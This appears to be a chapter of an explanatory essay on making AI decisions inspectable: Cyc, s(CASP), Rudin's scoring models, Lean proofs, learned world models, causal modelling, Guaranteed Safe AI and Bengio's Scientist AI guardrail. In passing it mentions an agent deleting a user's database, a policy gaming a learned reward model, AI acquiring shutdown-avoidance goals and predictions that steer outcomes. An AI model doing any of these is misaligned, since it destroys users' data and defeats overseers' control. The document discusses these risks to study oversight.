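If an agent's knowledge consisted of statements and rules that people had written, its log could list every one that led to a decision. An investigator would not have to guess why the agent deleted a database. Cyc, the project Doug Lenat led, is the largest attempt to build such a system.

### A parent watching a first step

Lenat and Marcus explain the method by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, which people find trivial to answer. Someone first has to express in formal logic that the person has a daughter and sees her walk, and that she has never walked before. The program then combines these facts with six everyday rules.

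1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so the girl is this person's child.
2. People love their children, so the person loves her.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
4. A first step is a significant achievement, so she has achieved something significant.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant, so the person is happy.
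6. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

In logic, the rule about love is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

which means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. To find the argument, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The facts and rules are given, so the assumption must be wrong. The statements it combined on the way are the answer to "why?", and Cyc also records where each one came from.

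This explanation is faithful because its steps are the ones that produced the answer. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition described carrying the 1, which was not how it had computed the sum.

The argument strongly supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the rules are true by default and have exceptions. If each of the six rules held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of cases. Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If each step were independently 99% reliable, all of them would hold only about 37% of the time, so a person could trace the whole argument and still be wrong to believe it.

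Default rules can also conflict. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, who lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But if most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, that is a stronger argument that he speaks Basque, because Cyc gives priority to the more specific rule. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Cyc could not detect the false premise by itself, but a resident who read the argument could spot it immediately.

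### Forty years of writing rules

Cyc's staff looked for missing rules in ordinary sentences. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know that it refers to the barn. The staff therefore wrote that horses have heads and barns do not, then generalised as far as they could, for example to "animals have heads". Good generalisations saved a lot of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs, and Cyc needs to be able to infer, for example, that a moose is not a mouse. One rule covers nearly all these pairs by stating that two groups in the biological classification share no members unless one contains the other.

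Building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions, nearly all of them general rules. Larger teams usually achieved less in total than smaller ones. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an archival history that puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed.

Speed was the other great difficulty. Cyc's language, CycL, can express almost anything people say, including what one government hopes another believes, but nobody knows a fast general method for reasoning in such an expressive language. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, therefore wrote specialised reasoners. It had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations, and another stores chains of locations in advance so that it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links.

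As a last resort, Cyc could use a general theorem prover, which in principle could work on any question. Lenat's team noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. But a system that relies on specialised reasoners can miss conclusions that follow from its own rules. If Cyc finds no argument that a drug is dangerous, that may only mean none of its reasoners could deal with the question in time.

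### Outside assessments of Cyc

Lenat and Marcus give examples of what Cyc can do but no test results, which Marcus's frequent co-author Ernest Davis had already asked for. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) reported that AI researchers generally regarded the project as "a very elaborate failure" and that very few of them used it. He thought too little evidence had been published for anyone to judge, so he did not endorse that verdict.

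Davis also explained why Cyc is hard to test. People wrote its assertions by hand, so almost all of them are presumably true, and checking a sample would reveal little. A more important test would measure how much common sense is missing, but nobody has a list of common sense to compare Cyc with. When Cyc fails to answer correctly, testers would also need to know whether it lacked the knowledge, lacked a suitable method of inference, ran out of time or ranked a wrong answer above the right one. Outsiders could not find this out without Cycorp's help.

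In the early 2000s, Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran an outside test of Cyc and two other systems. It gave each system's team four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The programs then had to answer 100 new exam questions, which the teams translated into formal language, and three chemistry professors marked the results. All three programs did about as well as an average student. Cyc came slightly behind the other two, one of which had started with no general knowledge at all. The professors rarely found mistakes in Cyc's explanations, but some ran to more than 16 pages and included so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to find. Chemistry exams don't test everyday common sense, and Cyc has changed since, but the test shows that a complete and correct trace of a program's reasoning can be a poor explanation for its reader.

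Cyc has had paying customers for decades, which Davis considered the one certain thing in its favour. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to explain why it chose each patient. In *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, Cycorp now advertises software for hospital billing, staffing and insurance disputes, and reports that more than 200 hospitals use it. These sales suggest that the products are useful for particular jobs, but a good specialised program with no common sense could satisfy customers just as well.

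Other researchers still want something like Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) summarise a workshop of more than 50 people who called for an open collection of knowledge that humans can inspect. They concede that neural networks and simpler databases have achieved much of what Lenat wanted Cyc for, such as translation and speech recognition. They base their case on tasks where the rules are known and mistakes have serious consequences, such as calculating income tax. They also blame restricted access for the lack of a community around Cyc, since the free version contained only a small part of it.

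### Cyc as a partner for language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc alongside language models. They did not expect it to replace them, because its command of English was too limited and its knowledge often had gaps, while language models could talk about almost anything. Cyc would check a model's claims, write out millions or billions of commonsense statements to train the model on, draw further conclusions from the model's output, and supply explanations. The model would translate English into CycL so that Cyc could learn from ordinary text.

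In one test, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given a question to translate into CycL, Cyc's formal language. The question asked whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it said that the date had touched the object, and it left out "you" entirely. Later models translate much better. The example still matters because a logical system works on the formal sentence and has no access to what the user meant, so if the translation is wrong, Cyc can reason perfectly and still answer a different question.

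Another problem with the plan for explanations is that Cyc's arguments do not describe how the language model arrived at its output. If the model recommends a treatment and Cyc finds a sound argument for it, that argument is a reason to accept the recommendation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, however, it would be a faithful explanation of Cyc's reasoning and at best a plausible one of the model's.

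In another project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc did work with a statistical program, which looked for correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases and found so many that most were probably noise. Cyc then searched for a chain of biological steps that could lead from each mutation to the disease. In Lenat and Marcus's example, a chain of more than ten steps ends in early osteoporosis. If that chain is correct, the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers can check in the records. The readable pneumonia model contained no such chain. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of Cyc's chains passed such a check.

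### The same requirements with a smaller program

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, argue that Cyc's 1,100 reasoners are unnecessary. They propose s(CASP), a free program that handles default rules with a few general mechanisms. A rule with an exception takes two lines:

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).`
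`ab(X) :- penguin(X).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `ab` stands for "abnormal". X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot show that X is abnormal. Penguins are abnormal. When someone asks whether Tweety flies, the program works backwards from the question. It finds that Tweety is a bird, tries to show that Tweety is a penguin, fails, and answers yes. Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin changes the answer to no. The steps of the search serve as the explanation, which the program can translate into English. When a query fails, a user can query its negation to see why.

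A family of learning programs called FOLD can derive rules from examples, so people do not have to write them all. FOLD would learn the two lines given here from data on one bird that flies and a penguin that doesn't. A person can then read the rules and correct them, as the pneumonia researchers corrected a weight.

Tudor and colleagues also have working systems that combine s(CASP) with other software. In a restaurant chatbot, a language model translates the customer's words into logical statements, s(CASP) determines what to ask next and what to recommend, and the language model translates the result back into English. Another system plans household tasks in a simulated home, often in less than a second. A Finnish company sells a guide to dosing clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, that uses s(CASP) and has a European medical device certificate. Tudor and colleagues have therefore built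 a version of the combination that Lenat and Marcus only proposed, but for narrow tasks in which programmers can list the relevant rules.

The broader claim, that s(CASP) meets nearly all of the requirements for trustworthy AI, rests on the researchers' own ratings. They added two requirements to Lenat and Marcus's 16 and gave s(CASP) full marks on 17 of the 18, compared with seven for Cyc, which they had no access to, and four for deep learning. Some of these marks are hard to accept. The researchers rate s(CASP) as fast enough and broadly knowledgeable, yet conclude that it still needs to be more efficient and to acquire a large base of common sense like Cyc's. They also fail Cyc on quantifiers after redefining that requirement as coping with missing information. Lenat and Marcus had meant handling ambiguities like the one about Swedes' kings and mothers, which CycL can express.

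### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cyc and s(CASP) represent knowledge as logical rules, but many important decisions require only a number, such as a patient's risk. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this number should come from an interpretable model. She reasons that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. An explanation that matches on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell whether a given case is one of them.

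A scoring system for seizures shows what she has in mind. Rudin and her colleagues developed it with neurologists for hospital patients whose brain activity doctors record with an EEG. A doctor adds up the points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| One of three particular repeating patterns | 1 |
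| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

For a total of s points, the estimated risk of a seizure is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)).

A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges has 2 points and a risk of 27%. If the EEG also contains brief rhythmic bursts, the total rises to 4 and the risk to 73%. The doctor can see why the estimate rose, and can disregard the higher estimate if she thinks the bursts came from a loose electrode.

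Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Outcomes such as crime and illness are partly unpredictable, so many different models usually predict them about equally well, and some of those models are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A program she helped to develop found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Florida. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) independently found that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

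The COMPAS formula is secret and may itself be fairly simple, so matching its accuracy proves little about deep learning. The pneumonia data are better evidence, because there a readable model scored slightly higher than random forests. Making a model readable also does not settle whether a factor should count. The three rules openly count being male against young defendants. A defendant's lawyer can see this and object, but a court still has to decide whether it is fair.

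### Images and language

Rudin's argument is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. In the seizure score, a doctor has already recognised the patterns in the EEG, which is the hardest part. A program that starts from the raw recording, a photograph or a paragraph has no such facts to score. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so reading a list of a million pixel weights would be useless, even though the list is simple in form.

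Rudin and her colleagues have tried to extend the approach to images. *This Looks Like That* (2019) describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples, such as the head of a known species, and adding up the similarities. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so a user can see how the scores add up without knowing the reason for each score. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that changes people would hardly notice, such as those from compressing the image file, could alter which parts the network matched.

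For open-ended language, nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large language model. The realistic alternative is a joint system like the restaurant chatbot, in which a network processes the language and readable rules determine the decision. A hospital could use a network to extract facts from a doctor's notes, have the doctor confirm them, and then apply a scoring system to them. This would let the doctor catch the network's mistakes, as long as the scoring system uses the important facts.

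### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stricter division of labour between a language model and a program that checks its work. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core is a small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Researchers give the model a statement in Lean and have it write a proof. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, and the model can use the error message to try again. The model may guess, imitate or make many mistakes, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust Lean's checker, which is far smaller than the model and the same for every theorem.

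Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in this way. These included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, though people first had to translate the problems into formal language, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics. These results show that deep learning systems can produce long chains of sound reasoning, at least where a checker can reject unsound ones, contrary to what critics had claimed.

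A proof also explains why its theorem is true, often in a way that people can learn from, but it does not describe how the model found the proof. If a mathematician suspects that a model took a proof's central idea from her unpublished work, checking the proof again cannot settle the question, because the proof would be equally valid either way.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a hospital wants proof that an infusion pump never exceeds a patient's daily limit, and an engineer writes the requirement in whole units as

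limit − dose ≥ 0.

If the engineer uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction never goes below zero. With a limit of 4 units and a dose of 9, Lean computes 4 − 9 as 0, and the requirement holds. A model could prove the requirement in one line for every possible dose, and the proof would be valid even if the patient received an overdose. The engineer should have written dose ≤ limit. Catching this mistake requires someone to read the statement carefully, which is feasible because it is much shorter than most proofs.

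Even the corrected statement is only about numbers in a program. It does not prove that 4 units is a safe limit for this patient or that the pump delivers the dose the program orders. Theorems about physics have the same limitation. A proof about the equations of fluid flow applies to the equations, which real water follows only approximately. Any proof that an agent's action is safe would likewise depend on the proof's assumptions about the physical world being true.

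## Systems built to predict the consequences of actions

Nobody can write a complete model of a kitchen or a street by hand, so several research groups train networks to predict the results of actions in such places. An agent can then compare the predicted results of possible actions before acting.

### Planning with a learned model

Zhu describes model predictive control, a common way to plan with such a model. It works as follows for a robot with a camera.

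1. An encoder turns the current image into a list of numbers that represents the state, and does the same for a picture of the goal.
2. The planner generates many candidate sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner scores each predicted state by its distance from the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

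The model contains nothing about any particular task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that an agent can therefore reuse it for a new goal, whereas an agent that learns only by trial and error for one reward has to start again. Planning with the model also leaves a useful record of the agent's predictions. If the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database had planned this way, its log would show what it predicted the command would do.

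The weak point is that the model has to use its own predictions as input when it looks several steps ahead. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor g, so that

new error = g × old error + 1 mm.

The factor depends on the situation. The values here are invented.

| Situation | g | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
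| A marble settling in a bowl | 0.5 | 1 mm | 1.9 mm | 2 mm |
| An arm moving through empty space | 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| A stick balanced on its end | 1.5 | 1 mm | 13 mm | 113 mm |

The robot carries out only the first action of its plan and then looks again, because each new observation resets its prediction error to zero. This doesn't help when the first action is irreversible, or when the right first action depends on something ten steps away, such as which side of an obstacle is passable.

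Searching for the highest-scoring action makes the effect of model errors worse. If 800 candidate actions are equally good and the model's scores for them contain random errors, the planner will choose the action whose score is most overestimated. The model's predictions for the actions the planner takes will therefore tend to be too optimistic, even if the model is right on average.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

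In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts an abstract representation of the future rather than generating the next frames of a video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with a field of grass. A model that generates pixels has to generate every blade, even though the blades' exact positions are unpredictable and irrelevant. Predicting a representation instead allows the model to leave out the grass and mainly represent the path of a moving object.

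*VJEPA* (2026) summarises LeCun's full proposal as having several levels, each predicting over a different timescale. A high level might predict the result of leaving the house, and a low level the result of moving a hand. The robot systems described below have only one level.

When a model predicts representations instead of pixels, its encoder can learn to give every image the same representation, which makes every prediction perfect and the model useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly. A less extreme version of the problem is harder to rule out. Zhu notes that a representation can keep whatever is easy to predict and lose something the agent needs to make a good decision. A hospital robot's encoder may, for example, discard a thin tube on the floor as it would one of LeCun's blades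 of grass.

Unlikely events can also disappear from a system's predictions. V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single answer, and its training minimises the absolute difference between that answer and what happened. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 if a child steps into the road and 0 if she doesn't, and she does so 10% of the time. Always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.1, while always predicting 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The training therefore favours predicting 0, which leaves out the 10% chance that she steps into the road. *VJEPA*, a different design with a similar name, predicts a range of futures, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, reports that it has so far been studied only in theory and in toy experiments.

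### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. The encoder, with up to a billion weights, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden parts of each clip. They acknowledge that these predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions, a limitation the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect from passive observation. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network of 300 million weights, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The videos included both failed and successful attempts.

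They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions without planning, and with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted for planning. The first two columns average 20 trials per task and the third averages 10, because Cosmos ran in one laboratory.

| Success rate | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
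| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. This difference matters for a robot, because a full pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos took over an hour. *From Generation to Simulation* describes the difference as a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidates in that time, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. The wider search may account for some of its lead in accuracy.

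The researchers gave the system considerable help. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, so the system never had to work out that it must grasp the object first. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems looked only one action ahead. At that range, frequent correction can make up for a fairly inaccurate model. In one reaching test, the model's best-scoring movement was about 5 cm when the correct one was 10 cm, but a robot that looks again after each movement will still reach the target.

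Scores on video tests were also mixed. Assran and colleagues combined the encoder with a language model, and the combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about short videos, and 44.5% on MVP, a test of physical understanding. MVP pairs nearly identical videos for which the same question has different answers. A model has to get both right, so guessing between two answers would earn 25%. Like Vafa and colleagues' tests on taxi routes, this pairing makes shortcuts less useful. V-JEPA 2 did better than earlier systems at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. When it could name five actions, its recall was 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

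### Larger models and longer plans

Planning further ahead helped with V-JEPA 2.1, an improved encoder from 2026, whereas it had worsened results with V-JEPA 2. The arm grasped a cup in eight of ten trials when the system planned eight steps ahead and in seven of ten when it planned one step ahead, a gain of only one success.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, provide much stronger evidence about what larger models can do. They kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder fixed and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, of which 6,692 hours of activity came with a record of the robot's actions. The prediction error fell with the amount of computation C used in training, following

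error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is the error that more computation cannot remove and A, α and γ are constants. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the errors of those with 4 and 8 billion. It also implied that the largest models were already near the limit for their training method and data.

In a simulated kitchen, models learned skills in a consistent order as computation increased. Learning to move the arm took about 10²⁰ operations, learning to move it while holding an object took three times as many, and learning to get around an obstacle took 10²¹ to 10²². No model could push an object towards a target with fewer than about 10²² operations.

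Getting around the obstacle also required a different kind of training. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models on only two of their own predictions in a row, and smaller models often beat larger ones. When the researchers increased this to ten near the end of training, larger models did better fairly consistently. This is direct evidence that accumulated error had limited the larger models, although the researchers raised the image resolution at the same time.

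They then tested the models on a real robot arm, giving them one picture of the final result and no intermediate pictures. For context, they also ran two models from the π₀ family, which choose actions directly from images and a written instruction.

| Success rate | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
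| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against reading this as a contest, since the π₀ models had different instructions and training. They suspect that those models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data. A planner that works from a picture avoids this problem. RoboJEPA's 27% on pick-and-place is far below the 65% to 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved with intermediate pictures. The figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed, but the gap suggests that the people who supplied those pictures had been doing a large part of the planning.

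RoboJEPA's plans are also hard for a person to check, because its predictions are lists of numbers. The researchers trained a separate network to turn these predictions into video. That network produces four frames for every one the model predicts, so it fills in motion that the model did not predict. A supervisor watching the video would see a plausible explanation of the plan that includes details the planner never used.

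### AMI Labs and the dispute over language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models. The company announced $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that documents medical consultations. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models and one of V-JEPA 2's developers, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The public evidence for LeCun's approach still comes mainly from the work at Meta.

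*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 make that hard to accept as a general claim. It is more plausible for physical tasks, because text contains little about how far to open a gripper. But the robot results support planning with a world model more clearly than they support avoiding pixel prediction. Cosmos performed poorly partly because it was slow. Researchers have since improved on V-JEPA 2 by first training the target encoder to reconstruct pixels and then freezing it. Robots using this encoder succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2.

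### Learned simulators

An agent can also use a world model as a simulator to train in before it is deployed. It tries actions in the simulator, receives a score and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Applying the policy after deployment is much faster than searching for a plan at every step. Training in a simulator also lets a driving system learn from crashes without hurting anyone.

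Engineers have long built simulators from physical laws and hand-written rules. *From Digital Twins to World Models* (Zheng, Niyato and colleagues, 2026) compares digital twins, which are simulators that copy a particular physical system in detail, with learned models, which keep only what matters for an agent's decisions. A digital twin is expensive to build and run, but an engineer can read its equations to find out why it gave a wrong answer. A learned model learns regularities that nobody has written down and needs less computation, but its errors are harder to trace.

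In driving, DriveDreamer-2 generates varied traffic scenes, including rare ones, while Drive-OccWorld predicts how the space around the car will change and uses this to plan. Training scenes can be useful even if they are merely possible, but planning requires accurate predictions of what the car's next action will do.

Practising in a learned simulator can hide a fault that the simulator shares with the system it trains. If a simulator had learned from recordings in which nobody crossed the road outside a crosswalk, Uber's car could have practised in it for a million miles without encountering the situation that led to the crash in Tempe. The score can also be wrong. Zhu explains that it often comes from a second learned model, and a policy can learn to get high scores from that model without doing the task well.

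World models may also improve robots without producing forecasts that people could inspect. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learned to predict future video and choose actions at the same time. In use, it skipped the video prediction and still did about as well as systems that generated it. Such a robot may have learned a lot about consequences, but it leaves no record of predicted outcomes when it acts.

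### Causal models as a training aim

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should build causal knowledge into AI systems so that the systems rely less on associations that stop holding when conditions change. They think this would also reduce conflicts between the requirements for trustworthy AI. They describe each requirement as a need for a model's behaviour to stay the same under certain changes. A fair model should not respond to a change in a protected attribute such as age. A robust model should remain reliable in a new setting, such as a different hospital. A private model should behave almost the same whether or not any one person's data was in the training set. An explainable model should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones.

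A model becomes less accurate if a developer applies these demands to every association in the data. Age, for example, affects the risk of disease, so a model that ignores everything related to age will miss sick patients. A causal diagram lets the developer block some paths and keep others.

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. They treat the influence of age on readmission as legitimate when it acts through laboratory results, but as unfair when it acts directly or through a patient's type of insurance. The data also contain measurement quirks that differ between hospitals. Suppressing all influence of age greatly reduced accuracy and did not improve robustness. Adding noise to every variable for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance. A model that used the causal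 diagram to choose its inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explanation. Another model, which had less causal information but was trained on data from several hospitals, did best in a hospital it had not seen.

The example shows that the conflicts can be smaller than they look, but it was bound to favour the causal model. The researchers generated the data from a diagram and then gave that diagram to the model. They also measured explanation by how much of the prediction came from causally justified inputs, and the causal model had no other inputs. They call the simulation a proof of concept and acknowledge that a wrong diagram can make a model ignore the wrong inputs. People also have to decide which paths are unfair, because a diagram cannot settle that.

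Training on data from many places is a partial substitute for a causal diagram, but it fails if the places have the same confounding. If every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, asthma will look protective in all of them. A method that looks for stable patterns would then keep this one.

### Finding the variables in raw data

A causal diagram needs variables, which the field of causal representation learning tries to recover automatically from raw data such as camera pixels. Binkyte and colleagues cite a result by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that this is impossible from passive observations alone without further assumptions.

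A small example shows why. Suppose medical scans reflect a patient's blood pressure p and temperature t, measured so that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. A network could represent them as p and t, or as

u = (p + t)/√2 and v = (p − t)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and p and t can be calculated from them. However many scans the network is given, the scans don't favour one pair over the other. But a drug that lowers only blood pressure changes p and not t, whereas it changes both u and v. Data from before and after the treatment can therefore show which variables a doctor can change separately.

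A robot can collect such data by moving one object at a time. But in medicine, there are many variables that no treatment can change without also changing others. Binkyte and colleagues point out a related problem with language models. The models' internal representations mix several meanings, so an engineer who tries to change one meaning may change others too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Recognisable variables matter for safety because a rule such as "never hit a person" is useless to a planner that does not represent people. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made such rules part of a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot give strong enough assurance about powerful AI systems, and that developers should instead combine three components:

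- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a checkable bound on probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI system can remain an opaque network, because the proof concerns what it does. For a driverless car, the world model might describe how vehicles and pedestrians can move, and the specification might limit the chance of hitting anyone to one in a million per trip. The verifier would have to show that the car's planned actions stay within that limit.

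The main objection is that such a proof is about the model and not the street. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model something as complicated as a human body accurately enough, or measure its starting state well enough, for strong guarantees about it. The Tempe crash gives a simpler example. If a world model contains no pedestrians outside crosswalks, a verifier could correctly prove that Uber's car never hits one. In general, if ε is the proven limit on the chance of harm and η is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

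chance of harm ≤ ε + η.

If ε is one in a million and η is one in a hundred, the real assurance is only that the risk is at most about 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly lower that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee depends on the world model, but argue that the model must cover everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. For instance, it could allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, which includes jaywalking even if nobody thought of it. The system could also compare the model with what it observes and switch to a simple, safe backup when the two don't match. Because the assumptions are written down, experts can criticise them, which is much harder when assumptions are implicit in a network's weights.

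This reply works best for systems with few ways to do harm. A cautious enough model of pedestrians would make a car slow down for everyone on the pavement, and the company would have to trade safety against usefulness again. An agent that sends emails or gives medical advice affects people's beliefs and choices, and nobody knows how to set comparable limits on those effects.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to develop the idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. The agency planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a world model and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems, in areas such as running an electricity grid. A grid is a sensible place to start because engineers already have good equations for it and can state many of its safety limits as numbers.

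Now that AI systems can write long computer-checked proofs, finding proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Building the world model and writing the specification are still difficult.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wants a world model that tracks its own uncertainty. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that training AI systems to imitate people or earn rewards could give them dangerous goals, such as avoiding shutdown. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone wrote it, without assuming the sentence is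 true.

The pneumonia records fit both the theory that asthma itself protects patients and the theory that intensive care does. With the invented numbers from the start, an asthma patient's risk of death under ordinary care is 7.5% on the first theory and 30% on the second. A system that considers the theories equally likely would answer 0.5 × 7.5% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 19%, and could report that the theories give different risks. A hospital would then know that it needed evidence other than more records of the same kind before sending such patients home.

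Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derived limits on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory that is. They do this by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In the hospital example, this method would use the 30% figure unless there was strong evidence against the second theory.

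In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the Scientist AI. The mathematical results assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. If none of those theories suggests that intensive care might explain the pattern, the system will confidently report 7.5%. There are also far too many possible theories to check, so any real system has to approximate, and its probabilities may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

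Predictions can also influence what they predict. If a widely trusted system forecasts a bank's collapse, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system that learned to prefer such forecasts because they prove accurate would in effect be acting on the world. Bengio and his colleagues discuss this danger and propose training the system so that it is not rewarded for the effects of its answers.

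Users of the Scientist AI could still supply the goals. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A robot uses the same loop to plan, but here a person or a short program carries out the actions. Companies have strong reasons to build such a system, because customers pay for finished tasks. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would then have to catch harmful actions by a system that its own predictions had made more capable.
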